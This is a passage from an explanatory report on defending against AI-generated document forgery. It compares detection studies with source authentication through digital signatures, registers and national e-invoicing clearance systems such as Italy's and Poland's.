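# Verifying records at the source as a defence against AI-generated forgery: the evidence from e-invoicing

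## What is a source-authenticated record?

A source-authenticated record is one whose origin and content can be checked with its issuer, whatever the copy looks like. Someone checks it either by verifying a digital signature that the issuer attached or by looking the record up in a register. For example, a bank statement is source-authenticated if a lender fetches it from the bank's own system, but not if the borrower emails it as a PDF, even if every figure in it is right.

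The older method is detection, which means judging from the document itself, by eye or with software, whether someone forged or altered it. A relying party is anyone who acts on a record, such as a buyer, lender, employer or tax office. Relying parties have mostly used detection or trusted what they received. Generative AI has made both riskier, because it can produce a clean-looking invoice, receipt or bank statement on request.

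The largest trial of verifying records at the source is in taxation. Under an arrangement called clearance, some tax authorities now treat an invoice as valid only after a government-run or government-approved system has accepted it.

### What one invoice is worth

Tax law makes an invoice worth money, mainly through value added tax (VAT), a tax on consumption that firms collect in stages. Each firm charges VAT on its sales, subtracts the VAT it paid on its purchases (its input VAT credit), and pays the difference to the tax authority.

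Suppose a merchant sells steel to a builder for 10,000 in a country where VAT is 20%. The invoice shows 10,000 net, 2,000 VAT and a total of 12,000, which the builder pays. The merchant owes the tax authority the 2,000, less any credit on its own purchases. The builder then uses the steel in a job for a household and charges 15,000 plus 3,000 VAT. It owes the 3,000 less the 2,000 VAT it paid on the steel, or 1,000. The household cannot claim a credit, so the authority collects 3,000 in all, 20% of the final price before VAT.

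Suppose the builder never bought any steel and made the invoice up. It still subtracts 2,000 from its VAT bill, although nobody paid that 2,000 to the state. The fake invoice also serves as proof of a 10,000 business cost. If the state taxes profits at 25%, the builder saves a further 2,500, for a total of 4,500. *Fake Invoices and Receipts in Accounting* (Thornton, Aljuaid and colleagues, 2025) calls this false invoicing, in which a business fabricates or inflates invoices that name it as the debtor and claims expenses it never had.

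A stranger can also use the same page to defraud the builder, by sending it in the merchant's name with a different bank account at the bottom and hoping the builder's accounts staff will pay the 12,000. The builder is then the relying party and bears the loss if they pay.

### Why a document used to be enough

Tax inspectors do not see goods being delivered, and accounts clerks often don't either, so both rely on paperwork. For a long time this was reasonable, because a good forgery took skill and hours of work, and the forger risked prison.

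Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, *Article IX. Authentication and Identification* (2011), a party who offers a document in court must normally produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is what the party claims. Rule 902 exempts a list of "self-authenticating" items, including public documents under seal, newspapers and trade labels. The committee that drafted the rules considered a seal sufficient because "forgery is a crime and detection is fairly easy and certain". It thought an official paper with a signature but no seal was easier to forge, so it required a second officer who has a seal to vouch for the signature. The committee also cited critics of the stricter common-law practice, who objected that it was only a slight obstacle to forgery but made litigants spend a great deal of time and money proving that genuine papers were genuine.

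Auditors have worked on a similar presumption. The international standard on fraud in audits used to state that they "may accept records and documents as genuine" unless they had reason to believe otherwise. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) has removed that sentence from the revised standard, which applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, but the principle remains in another standard. *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025), by the IAASB's staff, explains that the sentence repeated that other standard and risked undermining the auditor's duty to investigate suspicious documents.

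Thornton and colleagues point out that a convincing fake invoice once took some graphic design skill and considerable time, whereas AI models now produce realistic ones in seconds, in bulk, from a text prompt. A forger who has a supplier's past invoices can have the model continue the supplier's numbering. Supporting papers have also become easier to forge. Arun Chauhan, founder of the law firm Tenet Law, estimates in ICAEW's *How to spot a fake AI-generated invoice* (2026) that within ten minutes someone could use AI to fabricate a whole email thread agreeing the price.

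The trend extends to identity papers. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of identity-document fraud, describes attackers with minimal technical expertise producing convincing fakes. It cites a prosecution that ended in a guilty plea over the sale of more than 10,000 AI-generated documents. *Trust but Verify*, a law review article, argues for abolishing some of the exemptions in Rule 902 because current technology makes fakes easy to produce. How often people and software still catch such fakes needs to be measured, but it is no longer safe to base a rule on the assumption that detection is "fairly easy and certain".

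### Four questions about any record

A relying party holding the steel invoice would like to know four things:

1. **Who issued it?** The builder, or a stranger, may have made it up in the merchant's name.
2. **Has anyone altered it?** The merchant may have issued an invoice for 1,000, to which the builder added a zero. The credit then rises from 200 to 2,000.
3. **Is it still valid and unused?** The merchant may have cancelled the invoice when the builder sent the steel back. Or the builder may have claimed the credit last quarter and be trying again, for another 2,000.
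4. **Is it true?** The merchant may have issued exactly this invoice, for exactly this amount, for steel that never left the yard.

The first three concern the link between the record and its issuer, so the issuer, or a register with the right entries, can settle them. The last one concerns the steel itself, which no signature or database entry can verify. A record is authentic if the named issuer issued it and it has not been altered since, and it is true if what it describes happened.

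Engineers who design these systems make the same distinction. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2024) sets out a common format for digital credentials such as degree certificates and driving licences. It defines verification as establishing whether a credential is "an authentic and current statement of the issuer". Software checks the format, then the cryptographic proof, then the credential's status if the issuer has provided for a status check. The document states that these checks do not evaluate whether the claims are true. Whoever relies on the credential has to decide which issuers to trust for which claims. The 2024 text was a draft. According to W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2025), the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, had published all but two of the documents in this family as finished standards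 by May 2025.

"Current" in this sense covers less than the third question above. A graduate can legitimately show the same degree certificate to fifty employers, so it is enough to know that the university has not revoked it. An invoice should produce only one credit, so somebody has to keep a record of its use.

Authentic records can contain false information. A forged record can also be accurate, as when an employee loses a taxi receipt and generates a replacement showing the right amount for a journey that took place. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Chongqing in which the authorities detained the publisher of a fabricated video of a bridge collapse, even though the post was labelled as AI-generated. The label was accurate about the video's origin, but no bridge had fallen. Courts also treat authenticity as a separate issue. The drafters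 of the American rules noted that a document can pass authentication and still be inadmissible, for instance as hearsay.

Authentication bears indirectly on whether a record is true. If a merchant has signed an invoice for steel it never delivered, it will struggle to deny having issued the invoice, and an inspector will know whom to investigate. Someone still has to check whether the steel was delivered.

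### How a digital signature works

A digital signature is a string of bits that software computes from the record and a secret number. It has little in common with a scanned signature. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out the procedure for federal agencies. The procedure works roughly as follows for the steel invoice.

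1. The merchant's software generates two mathematically linked numbers. The merchant keeps one of them, the private key, secret, and lets anyone have the other, the public key.
2. The merchant proves its identity to a certification authority, an organisation that vouches for keys. The authority issues a certificate that ties the merchant's name to its public key.
3. To sign an invoice, the software first runs it through a hash function, which condenses a file of any length into a short digest of fixed length. Finding two different files with the same digest is infeasible in practice, so adding a zero to the amount gives a different digest.
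4. The software combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature, and sends invoice and signature together.
5. The builder's software computes the digest afresh from the invoice it received. Using the merchant's public key, it tests whether that digest and the signature fit.

A toy version of RSA, one of the three methods NIST approves, shows how anyone can check a signature without being able to make one. The public key consists of two numbers, *n* and *e*, and the private key adds a third, *d*. For a digest *h*, the signature is

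*s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. The check is whether *s*^*e* mod *n* gives back *h*. Let *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, and let the digest of the invoice be 5. The signature is 5^7 mod 33 = 14. The builder computes 14^3 = 2,744, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches. Had someone altered the invoice so that its digest became 6, the remainder would still be 5 and the check would fail. Signing requires the 7. With numbers this small anyone could work it out, because 33 is plainly 3 × 11. Real RSA keys use an *n* of more than 600 digits, which nobody can split into its factors in practice, and they format the digest in a prescribed way before signing.

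The mathematics behind a digital signature is dependable, but the relying party has to take other things on trust, above all that the public key really belongs to the merchant. NIST warns that without that assurance, anyone with a working key pair could sign a message and claim that the signer was the President of the United States. In *A forgery attack on the Block.co blockchain-based digital credential certification system*, Zonneveld, Rafaiani and Baldi (2026) got a commercial certificate service to accept a forgery because nothing reliably tied the issuer's account to the real institution.

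The relying party also has to trust that only the merchant controls the private key. A valid signature shows that someone used the merchant's key, and an intruder on the merchant's computer may be able to use it too. ICAEW describes a related case from 2024 in which an Australian construction firm paid an AU$900,000 invoice sent from its supplier's genuine email address. Criminals had broken into the supplier's system and changed the account details. The firm's bank later recovered most of the money.

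A signature also doesn't record what happens to an invoice after it is signed. A copy of a signed invoice passes the check every time it is presented, even after the merchant cancels the sale. A signature alone therefore covers origin and alteration, but not the third question.

### How a register lookup works

With a register, the merchant or a public authority stores each invoice, or its digest, in a database under a reference number. The relying party sends the number, gets back the entry, and compares it with the copy in hand. If the builder has changed 1,000 to 10,000, the entry still shows 1,000. The entry can also carry a status such as "cancelled" or "credit claimed", so the relying party can check whether the invoice is still valid and whether it has already been used, if the operator keeps the status up to date.

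The idea is very old. Duranti (1989), in *Diplomatics*, explains that in the ancient world a document owed its authenticity to being preserved in a temple, public office, treasury or archive, not to anything in the document itself. People eventually exploited this by depositing forgeries in these places. Lawmakers responded with practical rules for recognising forgeries, first in Justinian's civil code in the sixth century. The scholarly study of documents dates from 1681, when the Benedictine monk Jean Mabillon published a treatise comparing about two hundred documents by their ink, script, wording, seals and other features. Forgery detection thus became a discipline partly because registers accepted whatever people brought in. American courts still regularly accept a public record on proof that it comes from the office that keeps such records.

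That history suggests that a relying party must above all trust the operator's control over who can write to the register and what they can write. It must also trust the operator to answer honestly and be sure it has reached the right register. A forger can print a false web address on a false invoice, so the relying party needs to find the register some other way. Wu and colleagues similarly advise confirming official notices through an authenticated channel and not treating a logo, seal or reference number inside an image as proof.

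Registers can also disappear. Zonneveld and colleagues note that a database controlled by the issuer is a single point of failure, and that once the issuer is gone, nobody can verify its records. Signatures are less vulnerable, but someone still has to maintain the chain of certificates for as long as people want to check them.

### The claim about e-invoicing

*Economy explainers* (2026), from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), describes an e-invoice as one that supplier and customer exchange in a structured digital format that software can process automatically. A PDF attached to an email does not qualify. The UK government has announced that businesses must use e-invoices for all VAT invoices from April 2029.

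A structured format does not authenticate a record by itself, since a forger can fill in the fields of a data file as easily as the lines of a PDF. The protection comes from safeguards around the format, which Thornton and colleagues say include sender authentication and real-time reporting. If the builder's accounting software accepts invoices only from the merchant's software, over a connection that identifies the merchant, it will not accept a picture of an invoice, however convincing it looks.

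In comments ICAEW published in March 2026, Ian Pay, its head of data analytics and tech, suggested that fraud becomes much less likely when invoices pass straight from the supplier's software to the customer's, and that this "essentially eradicates" the danger from fakes made with AI. Thornton and colleagues also recommend e-invoicing, but they expect stolen credentials and dishonest employees who enter false data to remain threats. Pay's stronger claim covers only fakes, so the benefit to a tax authority or a business depends on how much of the money lost to false invoices goes to fakes rather than to authentic invoices for goods that nobody delivered.

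## How well can people and software still spot a forged document?

### How common are AI-made fakes?

There is no reliable count of forged invoices, whether made with or without AI. The best recent figures are for expense receipts, and they come from companies that sell expense-checking software. One of them, AppZen, found no AI-generated receipts among the fakes it flagged in March 2025. By mid-May 2026, they made up 70.8% of its flagged fakes, according to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026), which took the data from Gaetano's Accounting Today article, *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* (2026). That share represents 1,471 AI-generated receipts, which 745 employees at 174 companies used to claim $148,143.

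The headline's "71% of expense fraud" is wrong because the figure is a share of the fakes that one vendor caught. It excludes fakes that got through and fraud committed with genuine receipts, such as claiming a family dinner as client entertainment. Some of the rise may reflect AppZen's software getting better at recognising AI images. Kunal Verma, the company's co-founder, says in Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* that fakes of all kinds are still an "extremely small percentage" of the receipts employees submit. AppZen's data show that forgers have switched from template websites to image generators, but provide little evidence of how much forgery there is.

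The speed of the switch is also uncertain. ICAEW's *Expenses fraud how to spot an AI generated receipt* (2025) reports that AI generated about 14% of the fraudulent documents in AppZen's data for September 2025. The Star's *When it comes to spotting fake receipts, it’s AI vs AI* (2025), published the same month, puts the share at about 30% of fraudulent receipts.

A survey paid for by Emburse, another expense-software company, suggests that the practice is much more widespread. *AI-Generated Receipts Are Here. Expense Controls Need to Catch Up* (2026) reports that 34% of 2,000 professionals admitted having used AI to make a fake receipt for a business expense. The figure was 40% in the United States and 29% in Britain. The most common reason was to get back more than they had spent. Atomik Research ran the survey online in May 2026, and Emburse has an obvious interest in a high number. The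 result is hard to reconcile with AppZen's count, which comes to about four employees per affected company. Either the software misses most AI receipts or many respondents overstated what they had done, and the published data don't show which.

The fake receipts AppZen caught were for small sums, about $100 per AI receipt against $182 for the older template fakes. Verma thinks employees choose amounts below the limit for automatic approval. One person submitted 45 fakes averaging just under $50, and the largest total for one person was $12,900. Expense fraud can cost much more. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners regularly asks its members about the largest workplace fraud they have investigated in the past 18 months. The Star reports that about 13% of the cases in the latest survey involved inflated or invented expenses, with a median loss of $50,000.

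### What did loan reviewers notice?

A lender can lose far more on one forged bank statement than an employer loses on a forged receipt, and lenders pay people to read applicants' paperwork. In October 2026, Ren, Shen and colleagues tested three people with experience of that work for *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*

The first author supplied 47 genuine PDFs, including bank statements, pay stubs and tax forms, from 12 banks, brokerages, card issuers, employers and payroll firms. AI coding agents then used a PDF editing tool to replace the author's name, address and identifying numbers with those of three invented applicants. The tool kept each issuer's fonts and layout, and the agents left every amount, date and balance unchanged. They produced 134 forged PDFs in three packages, one for each applicant.

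Each reviewer received one package and carried out an ordinary loan review, which included checking the files' authenticity. Nobody told them the files had been altered. They marked each file "Clear", "Suspicious" or "Insufficient information" and gave their reasons. One reviewer skipped two files, which left 132 judgements.

The researchers checked each stated concern against the genuine original to see whether it pointed to something the forgery had changed. It did in 14 cases (10.6%). The reviewers marked 115 files as clear and 15 as suspicious. For three of the suspicious files, they cited only features that were also in the genuine documents, such as a large transfer out of a savings certificate and an account with a zero balance.

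All 14 well-founded concerns were about ID numbers that did not match. The editing had introduced contradictions, such as two different numbers for the same account in one statement. The researchers knew about these and left them in.

| What the forged file contained | Files judged | Well-founded concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers that contradicted each other within the file | 23 | 9 (39%) |
| Numbers that contradicted only another file in the package | 78 | 5 (6%) |
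| No contradiction | 31 | 0 |

No reviewer recognised a forgery by its appearance. Reviewers complained about cropped-looking transactions or uneven backgrounds in seven savings statements, but the genuine statements have the same shaded bands. Those seven count as successes only because the reviewers also noticed mismatched account numbers. No reviewer mentioned that some pay stubs still had the original holder's name in their bookmarks, although the reviewers' PDF viewers may not have displayed it.

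A more careful forger could have removed the clue behind all 14 concerns by using one consistent set of numbers for each applicant. The study did not test whether reviewers would then have found other evidence or called the bank. Forgers who change amounts as well as names have a harder job, because the running balances still have to add up.

The 10.6% rate can't be generalised to other underwriters, because there were only three reviewers and each saw a different package, so a reviewer's skill can't be separated from the difficulty of the package. The packages contained no genuine files, so the study gives no false-alarm rate. The reviewers earned $25 or $30 for a task advertised as taking one to three hours, and nobody recorded how long they spent. One of them later reported mislabelling the results and changed 18 files from "Suspicious" to "Clear". A real lender would also run other checks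 before paying out. According to the paper, its authors work for Scam.ai, a company that develops fraud-detection products and benefits if human review looks weak. The pattern in the table is more informative than the overall rate. The reviewers sometimes noticed contradictions, mostly when both numbers were in the same file, and they noticed nothing when there was no contradiction.

### How does software do on forgeries from new models?

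Software can examine every pixel. Detectors often do very well on the kinds of forgery in their training data, but much worse on forgeries from AI models whose output was not in that data.

*AIForge-Doc* (2026), a benchmark that Ren co-wrote, consists of receipts and forms in which AI has replaced a number, such as the total. It measures detectors by their AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen forgery a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine document. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. TruFor, a detector for manipulated photographs, scored 0.751, down from 0.96 on an older test. DocTamper, a detector built for documents, scored 0.563, down from 0.98 on its own test data. Its score for locating the altered area, where 1 is an exact match, fell from 0.71 to 0.02. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, had an AUC of 0.509.

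In a larger test, *Beyond Natural Images* (September 2026), Fu, Yan and colleagues produced fakes with 13 image generators, including OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. Some fakes were entirely new documents, and others were real documents in which a generator had changed a key detail, such as an amount or a date. Half of the images in each set were genuine, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

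The best of nine existing detectors, PROBE, averaged 70.2%. The researchers then trained a detector of their own on photographed documents, some genuine and some that an older image model had reconstructed. They had it examine the part of each page with the densest text. It averaged 85.3%, although none of the 13 generators had contributed to its training data. Accuracy varied widely with the generator:

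| Source of the fakes | PROBE | Detector trained on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Seedream 4.5, edited photographs of documents | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| GPT-Image-2, whole documents | 51.2% | 83.9% |
| Nano Banana 2, whole documents | 63.9% | 60.5% |
| Nano Banana 2, edited photographs of documents | 50.4% | 60.6% |
| Nano Banana 2, edited born-digital documents | 36.1% | 50.0% |
| Average of all 17 sets | 70.2% | 85.3% |

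Born-digital documents, such as most bank statements and many invoices today, never existed on paper. On forgeries of these made with Nano Banana 2, the better detector did no better than guessing, and PROBE did worse. Both detectors caught almost all forgeries made with Seedream 4.5, so PYMNTS goes too far in claiming that an AI-generated receipt offers "nothing to detect at the image level". But forgers choose their own tools, so anyone relying on a document should pay more attention to the detectors' worst results than to their average.

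Software also finds fake documents harder to detect than fake photographs. Fu and colleagues used the same generators to make both, and set each detector to wrongly flag 5% of genuine images. The best detector, DDA, caught 73% of the fake photographs but only 59% of the fake documents. Much of a page is blank and gives a detector little evidence. The useful traces tend to lie along the edges of letters, while standard detectors often analyse only the centre of an image.

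The right cut-off score for flagging a forgery also depends on how dense the text is. To keep false alarms at 5%, one detector needed a cut-off of 0.78 on blank parts of a page but 0.21 on dense text. A company that uses a single cut-off will therefore get different error rates for a sparse receipt and a crowded contract.

Specialised detectors are improving. *DocShield* (2026) describes a model that examines the visual evidence in several stages before giving a verdict. On a test of altered text that it had not been trained on, it reached an F1 score of 79.8%, against 56.4% for GPT-4o. (F1 combines the share of forgeries a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.) It takes about 35 seconds to check each high-resolution image, which is acceptable for a loan application but slow for millions of receipts. Developers can also retrain their detectors when a new generator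 comes out, but until they do, forgeries made with it are harder to catch. In AppZen's *AI-generated fake receipts*, Verma explains that the company combines several models because there is "no single, foolproof way" to detect the latest fakes.

### Are identity documents harder to forge?

Passports and driving licences carry features meant to resist copying, such as microprinting, laser-engraved portraits and holograms. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, January 2026) examines how well image models imitate these features. The models included open ones such as Stable Diffusion, Flux and Qwen, and Google's commercial Nano Banana Pro. They were used to generate cards from scratch, place a clean card template in a realistic scene, swap portraits and add text.

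The results looked plausible until they were examined closely. Microtext turned into unreadable symbols, and portraits meant to look engraved resembled greyscale digital photographs. When a model changed one part of a card, it often smoothed away the security pattern around it. Vinogradov concluded that these models pose a limited threat where someone checks materials and textures. This was one expert's qualitative judgement of selected examples, and Vinogradov did not report a success rate.

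Newer models may have fixed some of these faults. Wu and colleagues, whose review runs to October 2026, report that developers now advertise accurate text in many languages and editing over several turns, so a user can repair one flaw at a time. They also cite Chinese press reports from April 2026 about people using such edits on images of identity documents. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* describes a public demonstration in Bengaluru in 2025 that produced highly realistic copies of two Indian identity cards, but it also found that image models still often garble non-Latin scripts. These are developers' claims and individual cases, and neither work measures how often forgeries from the newest models pass checks.

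The survey tested detectors on synthetic identity cards they had not encountered before. Even the best publicly available models, at settings that prioritised security, classified more than 25% of the fakes as genuine.

The two works differ on how OnlyFake, the website whose operator pleaded guilty, made the documents it sold for about $15 each. The survey treats them as AI-generated. Vinogradov suspects that the site mainly inserted new details into templates of real documents and used AI, if at all, for extras such as portraits and signatures. According to media reports, the site's images passed identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges and payment companies. If Vinogradov is right, those checks were already weak before image models became good enough to forge a whole card.

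The protection that security features give depends largely on how the relying party sees the document. A border officer can tilt a passport under a lamp, while an online bank may receive only a phone photograph. Vinogradov warns that blur, compression and poor light can hide the flaws that reveal a forgery, and suggests asking the customer for a short video of the document being tilted. A video doesn't help with an ordinary invoice or bank statement, which has no hologram.

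### Can software compare a file with the issuer's genuine ones?

Besides the visible page, a PDF can record which program produced it, which fonts it uses and how many times someone has saved changes to it. These details prove little on their own, because one issuer's system may add a second revision to every file while another's never does.

El Jakani, Rhazi and colleagues (2026), in *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints*, therefore compare a file with genuine ones from the same issuer. They designed the method for French sick-leave certificates, which online medical platforms deliver as PDFs, mostly without a digital signature. It works as follows:

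1. The operator collects genuine certificates from an issuer and records what they have in common, including the program that produced them, the fonts, the number of revisions and the web address in the QR code. This profile is the issuer's fingerprint.
2. When a new certificate arrives, the software compares it with the fingerprint of the issuer it names. Each kind of deviation has a fixed score out of 100. An unfamiliar font scores 65, for example, and a trace of a known editing program scores 85.
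3. The software calculates a weighted average of the scores from its different checks. It also takes 90% of the highest single score, so that normal results elsewhere cannot hide one serious anomaly. The larger of the two figures is the final score.
4. A certificate that scores above 49 is suspicious and goes to a person for review. Above 69, the verdict is falsification.

Suppose an employee changes the date on a certificate in the design program Canva and exports it again. Canva's name scores 85 under metadata (weight 0.35), and a new font scores 65 under fonts (weight 0.30). All the weights add up to 1.30.

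Weighted average = (0.35 × 85 + 0.30 × 65) / 1.30 = 37.9

90% of the highest score = 0.9 × 85 = 76.5

The final score is 76.5, so the verdict is falsification.

In the paper's own test, the method flagged all 300 forgeries by people who either left traces of their editing or hid only the obvious ones, and none of the 60 genuine certificates. Without the fingerprints, the same checks gave every file a score of 49.5, genuine or forged. Even with them, the method missed all 60 forgeries in which the forger had restored the original metadata and reused a font already on the page, giving each a score of zero.

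The test used artificial certificates from two invented issuers. Because the rules are fixed, every forgery of the same type for the same issuer received the same score. The 300 successes therefore amount to five techniques tried on two issuers, and they don't show how the method would perform on real certificates. The editing tool in the underwriter study also kept the issuer's fonts, so AI agents may soon routinely produce the more careful kind of forgery.

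This approach also depends on the issuer, which must supply genuine examples or approve the profile, and repeat this whenever its software changes. An issuer willing to do that could probably sign its certificates instead. El Jakani and colleagues agree that signed data should take precedence where it exists.

### Why are most alarms false?

Even a much better detector would have trouble because most documents are genuine. In an invented example, a company receives 100,000 documents a year, of which 1% are forged. Its detector catches 90% of the forgeries and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine documents.

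- Of the 1,000 forgeries, it flags 900 and misses 100.
- Of the 99,000 genuine documents, it flags 4,950.
- It therefore flags 5,850 documents, and only 900 of them, or 15%, are forgeries.

In general, if *p* is the share of documents that are forged, *d* the share of forgeries the detector catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are forgeries = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

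If only 0.1% of the documents were forged, fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct. With 1% forged, the company would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.9% for half of its flags to be correct.

The hypothetical detector is also better than the real ones described above. DDA caught 59% of fake documents with the same 5% false-alarm rate, and at those rates only about 11% of the flagged documents would be forgeries. Benchmarks in which half of the images are fake hide this problem. A detector that is right 85% of the time on such a benchmark sounds useful, but most of its flags can be false alarms when nearly every document it checks is genuine.

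False alarms waste time and goodwill. If each flag took ten minutes to check, the company in the example would spend 975 hours a year on checks, mostly of documents from honest customers and suppliers. Staff who learn that more than five in six flags are false may also start to approve flagged documents without checking them properly.

### Where is detection still useful?

Detection can help a relying party decide which documents to check further. In the invented example, the company could confirm only the 5,850 flagged documents with their issuers. This would take about a seventeenth of the work of confirming all 100,000 and would expose 900 of the 1,000 forgeries. The company would still accept the other 100 forgeries, which may be tolerable for taxi receipts but not for mortgages.

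Some checks hold up well against better image generators because they test a document's content, not its appearance. *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models* (Schmidberger, Eberhardinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for scanned documents such as passports, birth certificates and driving licences. One of its rules tests whether the issue date was a working day in the issuing country. Another looks for the same document number elsewhere in the database. The most complicated rule tests whether the number fits the date, given other documents of the same type, so it can flag a passport that looks perfect but has an impossible number. The researchers trained language models to write more rules like these as short programs, which experts can read and correct before using them. A warning from the system doesn't prove forgery and only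 shows an expert where to look.

Loan applications would suit similar checks. The underwriters missed most of the contradictions between files, but software can easily compare account numbers across 47 documents. Ren and colleagues recommend testing such comparisons, with two cautions. First, the checks will produce false alarms, because honest applicants can have several accounts or a recent change of address. Nobody has measured the rate of false alarms in this setting. Second, matching numbers do not show that the bank issued the statement, so a lender needs the bank itself to confirm that.

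Employers can look for patterns across many claims. A single $50 receipt reveals little, but 45 of them from one person may stand out. Employers can also compare a claim with other records. AppZen once flagged a batch of AI-generated receipts for flights and hotels in Bangkok, and further investigation showed that the employee had not visited the city. PYMNTS recommends matching receipts to card transactions, a record that the employee does not control. The recipient may have to judge the document itself if the purchase was made in cash, or if the issuer has closed or keeps no register.

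If an invoice is genuine and its details are consistent, none of these checks will reveal that the steel it lists never left the merchant's yard. To find such invoices, tax authorities search their data for ghost firms, which are registered companies that do no real business and issue invoices so that others can claim false deductions.

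## How does invoice clearance work, and which frauds can it stop in principle?

Since 1 January 2019, Italian merchants have had to send almost every domestic invoice through the Sistema di Interscambio ("exchange system"), which the revenue agency runs. Just emailing an invoice to the customer doesn't count as issuing it. The system forwards the invoice to the buyer, and the agency gets the data. Lotito Fedele (2025), in *Digital VAT Reporting in the EU*, describes Italy as the first EU country to require this of private firms on such a broad scale.

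### One invoice through the Italian system

Italy's standard VAT rate is 22%, so an Italian invoice for 10,000 worth of steel carries 2,200 in VAT and the builder pays 12,200. A guide by Agenzia delle Entrate (2025), the revenue agency, sets out the route that the invoice takes:

1. The merchant fills in the invoice in its accounting software or in one of the agency's free programs, which saves it as an XML file. In XML, a label marks each piece of information, so software can tell the VAT amount from the invoice number. The file also contains the electronic address where the builder wants to receive invoices.
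2. The merchant sends the file to the exchange system through the agency's website or app, by certified email or over a direct link between servers. An accountant or software company can do this on the merchant's behalf.
3. The system checks the file, which takes between a few minutes and five days, depending on how busy it is.
4. If the file fails a check, the sender gets a rejection receipt with an error code. In law, the merchant has not issued an invoice, so it must correct the mistake and send the file again.
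5. If the file passes, the system forwards it to the builder and sends back a delivery receipt. The receipt gives the file's unique number and its digest.
6. The builder can deduct the 2,200 from the date of delivery. If the builder's mailbox is full, the file waits in the builder's private area of the agency's website, and the right to deduct begins when the builder opens it there.

The agency can then compare the VAT on a firm's invoices with the VAT the firm declares and pays. It also uses the data to prepare draft VAT registers and returns for many businesses.

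If the merchant emails a PDF instead, the law treats the invoice as never issued. Agenzia delle Entrate confirmed in a ruling that an invoice cannot count as issued until the seller has sent it to the exchange system. The merchant faces a fine and the builder loses the 2,200 credit. The builder therefore has a good reason to withhold payment until the file arrives, so business customers in effect help enforce the rule. Households have no such reason because they claim no credit.

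### What does the system check?

The system tests whether:

- the file contains the details that the law requires, such as the two parties, the date, a description of the goods and the VAT;
- the tax numbers of both parties exist in the national tax register;
- the file gives a delivery address;
- the VAT equals the net price multiplied by the rate;
- anyone has already sent in the same file;
- the signing certificate is valid, if the sender signed the file.

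All these checks are formal. The European Commission describes the Italian checks as "basic". An invoice for steel that was never delivered passes if both firms exist and the tax is calculated correctly, for example 2,200 on 10,000 at 22%. The arithmetic test doesn't show whether 22% is the right rate for the goods. Poland's system doesn't verify rates either, as IAS Łódź, a regional tax office, warns medical practices in its training slides.

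Clearance does not always confirm even the sender's identity. A merchant that uses the agency's website logs in with an official digital identity, but the system also accepts unsigned files from mailboxes and connections that don't belong to the seller named on the invoice. This helps small firms whose accountants do their invoicing, but it may also let a fraudster submit an invoice in a merchant's name.

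The merchant can register the channels it normally uses, and the agency then sends a warning whenever an invoice in the merchant's name arrives by another route. The merchant can also see all the invoices issued in its name on the agency's website. This makes a false invoice in the system visible to the firm best placed to recognise it, whereas a forged PDF could sit in the builder's files for years without the merchant knowing.

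The agency's records have gaps too. According to the European Commission, the agency keeps the fiscal data from each invoice to fight fraud, but not the nature or quantity of the goods. Businesses with no establishment in Italy don't have to send invoices through the system, even for sales that are taxable there. The law forbids health providers to use the system to invoice patients for treatment, because those invoices contain sensitive data. Very small firms were exempt at first, but the last exemption based on turnover ended in January 2024.

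### How do other countries do it?

In India, firms above a turnover threshold upload each business invoice to an official registration portal. The portal returns a reference number computed from the seller's tax number, the financial year and the document's type and number. It also returns a QR code that it has digitally signed. The seller then sends the invoice to the buyer, either electronically or on paper. Anyone who scans the code can verify the signature and compare the main invoice details in the code with those on the page. Even a printout is therefore a source-authenticated record, which a lender can check without access to either firm's tax account. In Italy, by contrast, only the two firms and people they authorise can access the stored invoices.

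Brazilian sellers sign each goods invoice with their own digital certificate, and the state tax authority must normally authorise it before the goods leave. A printed summary with a 44-digit key travels with the lorry, so a roadside inspector can look up the invoice and compare it with the load. Buyers can also tell the authority if they don't recognise a purchase in their name. The inspector or the buyer may know whether the sale happened, which the authority can't tell from the file alone.

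Chinese sellers create their invoices on the tax authority's unified platform, which assigns the invoice numbers. The authority also limits how much a firm can invoice in a month and adjusts the limit to the firm's record and perceived risk. The limit can restrict how much a newly registered ghost firm invoices before anyone investigates, but it doesn't show whether any particular invoice is true.

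Poland began making its e-invoicing system, the Krajowy System e-Faktur (KSeF), compulsory in 2026. The finance ministry confirmed the timetable in a reply to a member of parliament, *Interpelacja 15189 Posła Wiesława Krajewskiego w sprawie funkcjonowania Krajowego Systemu e-Faktur* (Ministerstwo Finansów, 2026). Firms with 2024 sales above 200 million złoty had to issue their invoices through KSeF from 1 February, and most others from 1 April. Those that invoice no more than 10,000 złoty a month have until 1 January 2027. The ministry will not penalise mistakes made in 2026. Businesses had to be ready to receive invoices through KSeF from 1 February, even if they did not yet have to issue them there (*Drugi etap wdrożenia KSeF*, 2026).

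Between 1 February and 1 March, about 190,000 businesses issued 40.7 million invoices through KSeF. Companies and other organisations, about 39,000 in all, issued 96% of the invoices, and sole traders issued the rest.

KSeF users must prove their identity, for example with a national electronic identity or a qualified signature, so it is harder than in Italy to send an invoice in someone else's name. According to training slides from IAS Warszawa, the Warsaw tax office, the buyer collects the invoice from the ministry's database, where it stays for ten years.

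### How does clearance differ from reporting?

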